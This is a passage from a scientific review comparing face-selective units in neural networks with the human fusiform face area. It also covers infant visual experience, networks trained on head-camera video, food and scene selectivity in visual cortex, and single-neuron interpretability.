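In an invented example where $s$ is 0.5, $\rho_c$ is 0.9 and $\rho_e$ is 0.3, the correlation over single pictures is 0.60. Averaging over 100 pictures per condition raises it to 0.89, although the network and the brain are unchanged. Janini and Cichy's conditions contained between 48 and 160 pictures each, so their averages would have hidden most disagreements about particular pictures.

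The groups also used different criteria for whether a network reproduces an effect. Suppose the FFA's responses to human faces, animal faces and objects are 10, 8 and 2, and those of a network's face-selective units are 10, 4 and 2. Both respond more to animal faces than to objects, so the network passes Janini and Cichy's test. But the difference between human and animal faces is larger in the units than in the FFA, which is the mismatch Dipani and Ratan Murty reported. They first found it by comparing one person with one network, then confirmed it with new photographs, the seven other people and ten networks.

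Even the overall figures are fairly close. Janini and Cichy's networks reached 0.73 against a ceiling of about 0.98, a gap of roughly 0.25. Dipani and Ratan Murty's best network was 0.32 below its ceiling. The exact difference between these gaps means little, because the studies used different pictures and different ceilings. The first ceiling is the reliability of a profile averaged over 32 people, and the second is the agreement between individuals. Both groups found a moderate match well short of what the brain data would allow, though Janini and Cichy emphasise the match and Dipani and Ratan Murty emphasise the shortfall.

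Janini and Cichy tested a single network design and used a looser localizer rule to pick units, which adds some uncertainty. Running each group's networks on the other's pictures would show how much these differences matter, but neither paper reports doing so.

Researchers disagree about what produces the preference for faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty argue that the units depend on superficial cues in the pictures used to find them. They point out that two localizers, or sets of such pictures, picked out largely different units in the same layer, whereas the brain's face regions are stable. Janini and Cichy found that their units still preferred faces, on average, across three sets of pictures. They suggest that better-chosen training images or some training in recognising people might fix the remaining failures.

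The evidence supports Dipani and Ratan Murty's view that current units are not equivalent to the FFA, but it does not settle whether general visual learning is the wrong explanation. A network trained on ImageNet differs from a person in what it has seen, in its design and in how it learns, and any of these differences could explain why its units don't match the FFA. Janini and Cichy acknowledge that they can't say whether face-specific training would do better, because they didn't test networks trained that way.

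### Are face cells face detectors?

Dipani and Ratan Murty's criticism assumes that face cells in the brain respond to more than visual features that faces happen to have. Recordings from monkeys make that assumption doubtful. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) analysed how neurons in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of objects that were not faces. The responses varied from object to object, and the pattern predicted how selective each cell was for faces. The pattern also gave information about a cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not.

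Features from networks trained on objects in general explained the link, but colour and simple properties of shape, such as roundness, did not. In the usual model, a cell's response is a weighted sum of such features, with the same weights for clocks as for faces. Its responses to clocks can therefore reveal something about its preference for faces, much as Khosla and Wehbe's networks recovered the human FFA's preference for heads from photographs without people.

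Other recordings are also evidence against calling face cells "face detectors" in a strict sense. Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and co-workers (2022) used X-Dream, the image-search method that Baek and colleagues applied to networks, to create pictures that strongly excited monkeys' face neurons. People did not see these pictures as faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) describes recordings from 371 sites in macaques. Many sites responded more to illusory faces than to matching objects, but the responses reflected the object's parts more than their face-like arrangement. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, face cells responded to the part of a scene where a body implied that a face should be, even when something else was there instead of a face.

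These cells can still be useful for detecting faces even though they also respond to other things. But "face-selective" describes only a cell's or unit's strongest responses, and its weaker responses to other images are part of the same tuning. If the brain's cells work this way, a network unit that responds to general features may still be a good model of them, as long as it responds to the right features. Comparing responses to hundreds of varied photographs is a good way to check whether it does.

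More recent recordings limit this argument. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) tracked the responses of face cells from moment to moment while macaques looked at over a thousand faces and 1,392 objects. They described each picture by 60 features from an object-trained AlexNet and estimated each cell's weights on those features separately from its responses to objects and to faces.

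Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two sets of weights were similar, as Vinken and colleagues' account predicts. The weights for faces then took less than 20 milliseconds to change, while the weights for objects stayed the same. In one face patch, 62% of the cells analysed clearly reversed their tuning along the main features that separate faces from objects, and cells became sensitive to finer differences between faces. With enough cells, the later responses were also better for telling individual faces apart.

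Shi and colleagues conclude that face cells first use a general code to detect faces and then switch to a specialised code to distinguish them. The strength of a cell's response did not explain the switch. Pictures of animal bodies without faces excited the cells more than some faces did, but only faces triggered the switch. Monkey faces triggered it reliably, dog faces less consistently and illusory faces only weakly. Vinken and colleagues had compared responses to faces and objects without tracking how those responses changed over time, so their findings are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues.

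In most of the networks in these brain comparisons, each unit has fixed weights and produces one response per picture. That response could correspond to the first phase of a face cell's response, but not to the second. fMRI is too slow to separate the two phases, so if human face cells behave like those of macaques, scans of the FFA mix them together. That could account for some of the gap Dipani and Ratan Murty measured, especially in the similarities between pictures, because the cells' later preferences differ from one another and would partly cancel in an average.

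## Infants and networks trained on what infants see

People photograph what interests them, often other people, which may partly explain why 17% of ImageNet's pictures contain faces. Nobody selects a baby's view in the same way. If faces were rare in that view, networks trained on photographs would be a poor guide to what a general learner could pick up from ordinary experience.

### Newborns and face-like patterns

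Infants prefer face-like patterns from birth, according to earlier work reviewed in *Non-Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* (Nikolov and D'Souza, 2026). In a common test, a researcher moves a simple drawing across a newborn's view and measures how far the baby's eyes and head follow it.

One explanation for newborns' preference for faces is an inborn template, perhaps as simple as two dark blobs above a third. Another is that newborns prefer any pattern with more in its upper half, and a face has two eyes above one mouth. Both explanations predict a preference for an ordinary drawing of a face, so researchers need to test top-heavy patterns that don't look like faces to distinguish them. *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2020) cites a study reporting that infants and adults prefer upright faces but not top-heavy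 patterns. That counts against the second explanation, unless the top-heavy preference exists at birth and soon fades.

Either a face template or a preference for top-heavy patterns would turn a newborn's eyes towards faces. The template would clearly be a face-specific prior, whereas the preference would favour faces only because they are probably the most common top-heavy things a baby sees up close.

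Tests on newborns don't entirely rule out learning either. Within 12 hours of birth, infants look more at their mother's face than at a stranger's, apparently because they connect it with her voice.

### Face-selective responses in the first year

In *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, an early fMRI study of awake infants, Deen and colleagues (2017) scanned six infants and found no region that responded more to faces than to objects. The same comparison found face-selective regions in three adults.

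Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*, suspected that the earlier infant data had been too noisy. They built a scanner coil, the part that picks up the signal, to fit infants' heads. They recruited 87 infants and got usable data from 52. Their main results come from 26 of these, aged 2 to 9 months, who were scanned with the new coil. The infants watched short videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes.

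The group looked within the area where adults have the FFA and picked the 5% of each infant's voxels that responded most selectively to faces over objects, then measured those voxels in the rest of that infant's data. The voxels responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other three categories. The result held when the group picked between 1% and 30% of the voxels. Data from an older coil showed no such selectivity, which supports the group's explanation for the earlier failure.

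The second measurement used the same collection of videos as the first, so it guards against noise but not against some peculiarity of those videos, in which every face was a child's on a black background. This matters because the candidate units in untrained networks showed a preference for faces that held within one collection but did not hold on others. Kosakowski and colleagues did rule out curved lines and coarse detail as explanations, since the object videos and the swirling patterns between blocks had more of both than the face videos, yet drew weaker responses. Skin colour remains a possible explanation.

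Kosakowski and co-workers later combined data from both coils in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*. The main analysis used 37 sessions from 33 infants, split by age. Even in the younger half, aged 2 to 5 months, the area around the FFA responded more to faces than to each of the other categories. So did a region in the superior temporal sulcus and, a little less clearly, one in the medial prefrontal cortex. Both regions also process social information in adults. They conclude that face selectivity in the FFA requires little visual experience. As further support, they note that adults born with cataracts that were removed by age two have normal responses in the FFA but weaker responses to motion elsewhere.

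Scalp electrode recordings give a slightly later age. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed infants a rapid stream of pictures in which one category recurred 0.857 times a second. If the brain treats that category differently, its activity should rise and fall at the same rate. The 17 infants aged 3 to 4 months showed no clear response to faces at that rate, while the 14 aged 4 to 6 months did. Responses to other categories came later, according to a published review of an earlier version, *When Do Visual Category Representations Emerge in Infants' Brains?*.

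These dates may not conflict. The younger fMRI group included infants aged four months and older, who could have produced most of the group's average response. The fMRI studies also used moving faces, and a young brain may respond to these more easily than to briefly shown still pictures.

Selectivity for categories other than faces also appears early. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) reports regions selective for scenes at 2 to 9 months, before infants can find their own way around. Either the brain is predisposed from birth to process several categories, or it can learn them within a few months.

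### Infant brains compared with networks

The largest of these studies, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), used no pictures of human faces. The researchers wanted a broader range of categories than the faces and scenes used in earlier work. Their final sample had 101 infants at two months, 44 at nine months and 17 adults. Each participant saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, crabs, trees and shopping carts.

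The group compared the patterns of brain activity for every pair of pictures, as Gupta and Dobs did with MEG. At two months, activity on the underside of the visual cortex, where the FFA lies, already separated animals from objects to some extent. After the researchers controlled for colour, size and simple shape properties, the match between brain activity and the division between animals and objects was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults, on a scale where 1 is the best match the data allow.

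They then compared the infants with three versions of AlexNet: untrained, trained with labels and trained without them. The trained networks matched the brain better than the untrained one at every age. Even at two months, the underside of the visual cortex most resembled the trained networks' later layers. An untrained network is therefore a poor model of a two-month-old's higher visual areas, though it might still be a good model of a newborn's. The untrained network did match the infants' early visual cortex better than the adults'.

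The match doesn't show that infants learned these features. The networks learned them from more than a million photographs, but infants could be born with some of them. O'Doherty and colleagues leave both possibilities open and point out that two-month-olds still have blurred vision and poor colour vision.

The study offers only a hint about faces. At every age, brain responses to rubber ducks grouped with responses to the animals. The ducks' eyes and beaks might explain this, but so might their birdlike shape.

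### How often infants see faces

An infant with little visual experience can still have seen a great many faces. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, gave parents a small camera to attach to their baby's hat and collected more than 100 hours of video from 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months. They took one frame every five seconds and had four people judge whether it showed any part of a face. A frame counted as showing a face if at least three of them agreed that it did.

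The youngest infants had faces in view for about 15 minutes of each recorded hour, and the oldest for about 5 minutes. The youngest also saw faces from closer up, mostly from less than two feet away. At all ages, more than half of the faces showed both eyes. An average infant's recordings included about eight different people, but a few of them accounted for most of the faces.

Jayaraman and colleagues combined these rates with published figures for infants' sleep to estimate that a three-month-old has been awake for about 800 hours, with a face in view for about 210 of them. By 11 months, the totals are about 3,100 hours awake and 620 hours with a face in view.

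At one view per second, 210 hours would give

$$210 \times 3{,}600 = 756{,}000$$

views of faces, about three times the number of ImageNet pictures that contain one. The comparison is generous to the infant, since successive views are nearly identical and show the same few people, whereas ImageNet's faces belong to a great many. But the youngest infants in the fMRI studies had probably had faces in front of them for more than a hundred hours, which is ample time for a general learner to have started learning about them.

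The camera also recorded what was in front of the baby but not where the baby was looking. *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* (2026) reviews studies that also tracked children's eyes, often during a few minutes of play with a parent. Children in those studies directed only 2–12% of their visual attention at faces.

Nikolov and D'Souza measured home playtime over a longer age range. They recorded 29 children aged 2 to 30 months, and an automatic detector found a face in 19.6% of the 5.7 million frames. In an earlier check, the detector found 78% of the faces that people had marked, and 97% of its detections were correct. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

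$$\frac{0.196 \times 0.97}{0.78} \approx 0.24$$

or about 24% of frames, if the detector performed equally well at all ages. Faces in the middle of the view became much rarer in early infancy, then slightly more common after the first year. In the upper part, they became more common during the second year and then less so. Most earlier cameras had a much narrower vertical view, so they would have missed many of these higher faces.

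| Visual input | How common faces are |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 17% of pictures |
| Youngest infants (Jayaraman and colleagues) | about 25% of waking time |
| Oldest infants, near 11 months (Jayaraman and colleagues) | about 8% of waking time |
| Home playtime, 2 to 30 months (Nikolov and D'Souza) | 19.6% of frames, perhaps 24% after correction |
| Eye tracking, often during play | 2–12% of visual attention |

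The frequency of faces in ImageNet thus falls within the range that infants see, though well below the level of the first months. Its photographs seem to include a realistic number of faces but may show an unrealistic variety of people. The infant figures come from small samples, mostly of well-off families in Indiana and Britain, and could differ where people carry or care for babies in other ways.

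### Networks trained on head-camera video

Researchers can now train networks on video of what infants see instead of on photographs. The best-known collection, SAYCam, has about 400 hours from three children. One of them, known as child S, was recorded for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 30 months, for a total of 194 hours (*Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, 2025). A newer collection, BabyView, has 863 hours and is the largest of its kind, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026).

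In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained networks without labels on 150 to 200 hours of video from individual children. They report that the networks developed useful high-level features using only general learning methods. Researchers can test what such networks have learned about the child's world with 58,000 labelled frames from child S, sorted into 26 classes mostly by what the child was looking at.

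*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) made label-free training more like infancy by showing networks grey, blurred video first and adding colour and fine detail later. Networks given the full sequence recognised objects and judged depth better than networks trained in the standard way, whether the videos came from cameras worn by infants or showed mainly objects. This fits the proposal, based on studies of children who gained sight late, that early blur helps vision develop. The tests covered objects, silhouettes and depth, but apparently not faces.

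Some networks also learn from the words a child hears. One of them, CVCL, was trained to match 61 hours of a child's video to speech recorded at the same time. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) found that CVCL's simpler features were like those of ordinary networks, but its higher-level features were quite different. Robust face selectivity in ordinary networks occurs mainly in later layers, so a network trained on infant video may not develop it.

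Nobody appears to have published a test for face-selective units in any network trained on infants' head-camera video. The test would be easy to run, since the localizer pictures and methods already exist. A positive result would show that a general learner can develop face-selective units from ordinary experience, with its few familiar people and many views of floors and furniture.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because SAYCam's recordings of child S begin at six months. By then, faces are becoming less common in infants' views, and infants' brains already respond selectively to them. *EgoBabyVLM* mentions earlier head-camera work that found a shift in what infants see, from faces to hands. At the rate Jayaraman and colleagues found in their oldest infants, 194 hours of video would contain only about 16 hours with a face in view:

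$$194 \times \frac{5}{60} \approx 16$$

That is less than a tenth of their estimate for a baby's first three months. A fair test would need video from those months, or at least a training set with a similar share of close, frontal faces.

### Training that simulates life before birth

Before birth, bursts of spontaneous activity called retinal waves sweep across the retina and help to organise the brain areas it connects to. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, simulated these waves with settings for chicks and trained small vision transformers on up to 160,000 frames of the simulation. They trained the transformers to give similar codes to frames less than a third of a second apart and different codes to frames further apart.

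Before training, the transformers grouped objects by colour. After training, their early layers became sensitive to the angle of lines, and their later layers grouped objects more by shape. Units in later layers also drew on larger parts of the picture. All these changes disappeared when Pandey and colleagues shuffled the frames, so the smooth movement of the waves seems essential.

Pandey and colleagues tested their transformers on pictures of lines, coloured shapes and objects, and did not measure any preference for faces. The waves contain no faces, so a preference for faces after this training would have to be a by-product of sensitivity to something simpler. An obvious next step would be to show the trained transformers the drawings used with newborns, along with top-heavy patterns that don't resemble faces. Such a network would also be a better stand-in for a newborn's visual system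 than one with random weights, because its training at least resembles a newborn's visual history.

They go too far in concluding that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the newborn visual system. The experiment shows that learning from waves can produce some of this organisation, but an animal still needs a retina that generates the right kind of waves, and genes help build that retina.

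### An inborn preference as a source of training data

These findings fit an old proposal, which Nikolov and D'Souza trace to Morton and Johnson, that a simple preference present at birth gives later development a start. In the modern version, a baby only has to look at faces more than at other things, and doesn't need a detailed idea of a face. A general learner can then build face-selective cells from what the baby sees.

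How much the preference contributes depends on how often the baby looks at a face that is already there:

$$\text{hours looking at faces} = \text{hours with a face in view} \times q$$

where $q$ is the share of those hours the baby spends looking at the face. With 210 hours of faces in view by three months, a baby with a strong preference and a $q$ of 0.8 would look at them for 168 hours. One with little interest in faces and a $q$ of 0.2 would still do so for 42 hours. These values of $q$ are invented, but they suggest that a preference could multiply the training data several times over without being essential to it. A young baby can't move away, and the adults who feed and carry it put their faces in front of it whether it looks for them or not.

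Evidence from monkeys partly fits the proposal. Normally raised infant monkeys preferred faces before they had face patches, but those raised without seeing faces came to prefer hands. Any inborn preference for faces was therefore either too weak to last without seeing them or easily replaced by a learned one.

The proposal doesn't explain why the FFA develops in roughly the same place in everyone. Arcaro's inborn visual maps would explain this if face selectivity developed in the part that handles the centre of gaze. The Vision Sciences Society's *The development of categorical object representations* also describes these maps. Kosakowski and colleagues doubt that simple visual maps are enough, because the infant FFA did not respond most to curved or coarse patterns. They acknowledge that a few months of experience could have changed its responses before they scanned the infants.

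They suggest that connections to other parts of the brain also help set the location. In children who can't yet read, the pattern of connections predicts where the area for written words will later form. Nobody is born with a template for letters, so connections can determine where the area for a category forms without encoding what the category looks like. The same could be true of faces. The early responses in the medial prefrontal cortex suggest that social parts of the brain are active soon enough to influence the process, but not that they do.

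Researchers could use networks to test at least the part of the proposal that concerns training data. They could train one copy of a network on whole frames of infant video and another on the areas where the infants were looking, then run the same localizer on both. If the second copy developed many more face-selective units, or developed them from much less video, that would be good evidence that a preference for looking at faces can speed up general learning.

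## Whether faces are a special category for general-purpose learners

Researchers who call faces special can mean that many learners come to distinguish faces from other things, that they do so with units dedicated to faces, or that they develop such units more readily for faces than for other categories. The monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues raised without seeing faces came to prefer looking at hands, so a general learner might treat any common and useful sight the way it usually treats faces.

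Readouts have picked out faces from the responses of object-trained networks, of networks that had hardly seen a human face, and even of networks with random weights. This is weak evidence that faces are a special category, since a readout with thousands of units to draw on could probably learn to pick out clocks or canoes as well.

Trained networks have units that respond most to faces, but whether these units are dedicated to faces depends on how strictly one uses the word "dedicated". Prince and colleagues removed different groups of selective units and compared how much each removal hurt recognition of each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The effects of removing face-selective units and scene-selective units had a correlation of −0.21 across categories, and the average correlation over all pairs of removals was 0.02. The face-selective and scene-selective units clearly have different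 functions, but the face-selective units aren't used only for faces, since removing them also hurt the recognition of dog breeds.

Neither finding makes faces special if networks also have units selective for clocks, shoes and mushrooms. The comparison with other categories has the least evidence, because most studies looked at only a handful of them. Prince and colleagues compared four categories in one network and found that selectivity was strongest for faces, but only slightly stronger than for scenes.

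### Three possible causes

One possible cause is that faces look alike and differ from most other things. Baek and colleagues tested this idea in untrained networks, using the 1,000 ImageNet categories and a set of faces from a separate database. The 39 ImageNet categories with selective units included the gazania, a daisy-like flower. The categories with the most selective units tended to have a simple layout, so the group asked whether those categories also formed tighter clusters in the network's responses. For each picture, the standard measure of clustering is

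$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to other pictures of the same category and $b$ is the average distance to pictures of the nearest other category. A score near 1 means a tight, well-separated cluster, and a score of 0 means that the picture is no closer to its own category than to its neighbour.

The number of selective units rose with the clustering score (r = 0.59), which accounted for about a third of the variation in that number. Baek and colleagues found no selective units below a score of 0.036. This is a low threshold, which a picture reaches when its own category is only 3.6% closer than the next closest one. They suggest that these results could explain why neuroscientists often find face-selective neurons but rarely find neurons selective for other objects.

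Some correlation is expected, however, because both numbers come from the same responses. If a category forms a separate cluster in a layer, some units in that layer must respond differently to it. The reported P value is also consistent with a sample of about 40 points, which suggests that the correlation covers only the 39 categories and faces, not the hundreds of categories without selective units. Photographers' habits could also contribute to the clustering. Face databases usually show one head filling the frame, and people tend to photograph flowers close up, whereas canoes might appear at any size and against different backgrounds.

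Frequency is another possible explanation, since faces are far more common in ImageNet than any labelled category. Recognizing faces might also require its own features. Dobs and colleagues' object-trained network learned features that were poor at telling people apart, so a network that has to recognize both objects and individual people well benefits from separate features for each task. Training without labels creates a weaker pressure of the same kind, because the network has to give different codes to hundreds of thousands of pictures that contain faces. This need isn't unique to faces, though. In Dobs and colleagues' study, food separated from other objects slightly more than faces did, and cars somewhat less.

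### An experiment that would separate them

The three causes occur together in ordinary photographs, where faces resemble one another, appear often, and belong to many different people. To separate the causes, researchers would have to build training sets in which each varies independently.

Clocks would make a good comparison, since they also look alike but are much rarer. Suppose a group trains self-supervised networks on collections of equal size. In one, they cut faces to 0.1% of the pictures, the share of a typical ImageNet category. In another, they raise clocks to 17%, the share that faces normally have. In a third, they keep the usual number of face pictures but take them all from ten people. They then run a localizer that includes clocks and test the selected units on held-out images. The causes predict different results:

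| Main cause | Faces cut to 0.1% | Clocks raised to 17% | Usual number of face pictures, but only ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces look alike and distinctive | face-selective units remain | little change, since clocks should already have units | units remain |
| Faces are frequent | most units disappear | about as many units for clocks as for faces | units remain |
| Telling faces apart needs its own features | fewer units | many clock units only if the clocks vary in detail | most units disappear |

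The causes could also combine. For example, likeness might determine which categories can get units, and frequency might determine how many they get. A fuller version would therefore vary all three causes at once, with several random starting points for each collection. It would also need people to check for stray faces, as Xu and colleagues did, and a way to handle animals' faces.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Studies of face-deprived networks come closest, but removing all faces changes their frequency and variety at the same time, and those studies had no comparison category that became more common as faces became rarer.

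### Food in the visual cortex

For years, the standard list of selective regions in the human visual cortex covered faces, bodies, scenes and words. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, asked what they would find if they didn't choose the categories in advance. They used the eight people's scans in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Their method treats each voxel's response as a mixture of a few shared patterns, or components:

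$$v_j(x) \approx \sum_k w_{kj}\,r_k(x), \qquad w_{kj},\,r_k(x) \ge 0$$

Here $v_j(x)$ is the response of voxel $j$ to picture $x$, $r_k(x)$ is the strength of component $k$ for that picture, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight of component $k$ in voxel $j$. The computer estimates the components and weights from the responses alone, with no information about what the pictures show.

Each person's data gave about 20 components, five of which were consistent across people. Four matched the familiar categories, and the fifth responded to food, from pizza to broccoli. After the researchers controlled for colour, curvature and texture, its response still correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings of how prominent food was in a picture. They also built a network model of the component and ran it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The 1,000 pictures with the highest predicted responses all contained food.

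Researchers had looked for food selectivity before and rejected it. Khosla and colleagues think earlier studies missed it because food-selective cells share voxels with cells that have other preferences. The average response of the voxels with the highest weights correlated with food ratings at 0.41, compared with 0.53 for the separated component. For faces, the voxels and the component were about equally selective. Face selectivity may therefore be well known partly because face cells cluster closely enough for a simple comparison to find them.

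The group also repeated the decomposition with equal numbers of pictures of faces, food, aeroplanes, clocks, horses, elephants, giraffes, trucks and motorcycles. Faces and food each got a highly selective component, but the other seven categories did not. The group had deliberately chosen food pictures that differed from one another, while the clocks and aeroplanes looked much alike. Similarity within a category is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for strong selectivity in the brain, at least when similarity is measured with an object-trained network.

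The analysis provides much less evidence about the effect of frequency, because people who see equal numbers of each category in the scanner still see faces and meals every day in ordinary life, and giraffes almost never. It does rule out the possibility that faces got a component only because the photographs contained so many of them.

Selectivity for food is still less well established than selectivity for faces. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, found two food-selective regions, but in scans from the same eight people. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, scanned six new people. The food component again responded more to food in everyday photographs, whether in colour or in grey, and somewhat more to food on tabletops. But it responded no more to food than to other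 objects when both were cut out and shown on a white background. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* suggests instead that the responses reflect things people pick up and use, whether food or tools.

### Categories nobody looked for

Researchers looking for face-selective units in networks took their categories from neuroscience. If a network had excellent units for spiral staircases, the usual localizer would not reveal them. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* (Hwang, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of classic brain studies, which it says start from preconceived ideas about the categories. Finding face-selective units with a face localizer supports the claim that such units exist, but it can't show that a network has more units selective for faces than for other things.

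Van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, analysed brain scans from three people and scored hundreds of categories by how strongly each engaged selective features in the higher visual cortex. Faces, bodies and scenes remained strongly selective, and other categories were selective too. This need not conflict with the earlier decomposition, because the five components that Khosla and colleagues found explained only about half of the reliable variation in the brain responses they analysed, which leaves room for weaker preferences or preferences that vary more between people.

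Van Dyck and Dobs ranked the same categories in neural networks and found that the order agreed only moderately with the brain's. A few properties, mostly about what a thing is, explained the brain's ranking, but it took more properties, mostly about how a thing looks, to explain the networks' ranking. Van Dyck and Dobs conclude that the visual cortex favours ecologically important categories, while current networks favour visually distinctive ones.

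Faces may be a poor test of whether networks and brains organise the world on the same principle, because they would stand out whether that principle was importance or distinctiveness. Food and clocks are more informative, because food is important but varies in appearance, while clocks look alike but matter less. Zheng and colleagues found a pattern of responses to food in a self-supervised network, but it largely disappeared when they trained the network on greyscale pictures. The human component also responds to food in greyscale pictures, but the people tested had learned about food in colour, so a fair comparison would train a network on colour pictures and test it on greyscale ones.

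Networks and brains also differ in their responses to categories other than faces. In Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, scene-selective units, unlike the brain's main scene region, did not respond more weakly to scenes with people in them. Body-selective units did not reproduce the body region's low sensitivity to clothing. The mismatch with the FFA thus seems to be part of a general difference between networks and brains.

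### Are single units the right place to look?

All of this work assumes that a unit is a sensible thing to measure. A network could represent faces perfectly well with no face-selective units at all. Suppose 900 units each respond slightly more to faces, by 0.1 standard deviations, and otherwise vary independently. With 288 pictures per category, each unit would have a t value of about 1.2, far below the cut-off of 7, and a localizer would find nothing. But the difference in their summed responses would be

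$$0.1 \times \sqrt{900} = 3$$

standard deviations, enough for a random face to beat a random picture of something else about 98% of the time.

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the brain uses such distributed codes or specialised modules. Researchers have a similar dispute about networks. According to *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), some report "grandmother cells" (units that stand for a single thing), others report object detectors that fall short of that, and others stress distributed codes.

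Prince and colleagues propose a compromise in which all the units in a layer together represent pictures, but each category relies on relatively few of them. As partial support, they trained a readout with a penalty that pushed 85% of its weights almost to zero. Its top-5 accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than without the penalty. The network's responses therefore allow a sparse code, but this doesn't prove that later layers use one.

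Research on language models has recently revived interest in single units, or neurons, which many researchers had given up on because a neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was mostly a misreading, and estimated that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, counting positive and negative responses separately. The essay also covers image networks, where a famous supposed counterexample was a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. That combination may be less arbitrary than it sounds, because a car's headlights and grille can look like a face.

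Cammarata also trained versions of an image network over a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, so one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. If the same holds for faces, the number of face-selective units depends on the network's size. A small network might have a few units that respond to any face, while a large one might have many units for particular kinds of face. Each of those specialized units would respond to only some of the localizer's faces, so it could fail a t test for face selectivity. Counting units would then be a bad way to compare how much two networks specialize in faces.

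Other work supports a weaker version of Cammarata's view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computations about as compactly as the artificial features researchers developed to replace them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that most neurons in one model had a single dominant function, but that some were truly mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

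A neuron can have one clear function and still share it with other neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly stood for related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons a model needs for each word or word fragment to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

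This suggests asking two separate questions about face-selective units. The first is whether such a unit has a function people can describe, which the work on neurons makes more plausible than it seemed a few years ago. The second is whether a network's information about faces is contained in those units. The evidence still suggests that it is spread across many units. For example, Dipani and Ratan Murty found that a layer predicts FFA responses almost as well without its face-selective units. But most of the new results come from language models, and nobody seems to have applied these methods to units picked with a face localizer.

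### Do different learners converge?

Some researchers see findings like these as part of a broader pattern. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different designs, training data and goals are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Their evidence is that better models are more alike in which items they represent as similar, even when one handles pictures and the other text.

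A common way to measure this agreement takes each item $i$, finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and calculates how many they share:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Two models that both group faces together could get a higher score on this measure even if they arranged faces differently in every other way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show faces, and $k$ is 10. If both models arranged all the pictures at random, they would share about 1% of neighbours. If each model grouped the faces together but arranged them at random within that group, the overlap for a face picture would rise to about 10%.

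The main technical criticism comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026). Researchers often compare two models by reporting the best match between any layer of one and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so larger models can look more alike by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring how high the scores went with the shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the growth in overall similarity with model size, but the overlap in near neighbours still grew. The exact distances between near neighbours did not match across models, though.

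In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can remove the trend when it is applied to a maximum over layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. The comparison with faces needs only the narrower result. Many networks group faces together, which is agreement about neighbours, but their face-selective units respond differently from the FFA to particular pictures.

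Similarity between models' representations can also come from the test used to compare them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on the data as well as the model, so the model's ability alone is unlikely to explain why representations align. If the test pictures contain one group that looks unlike the rest, almost any model will separate that group from the others. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that hard problems can make language models' internal states more alike by spreading their attention thinly, so this similarity is little evidence that the models have found the truth.

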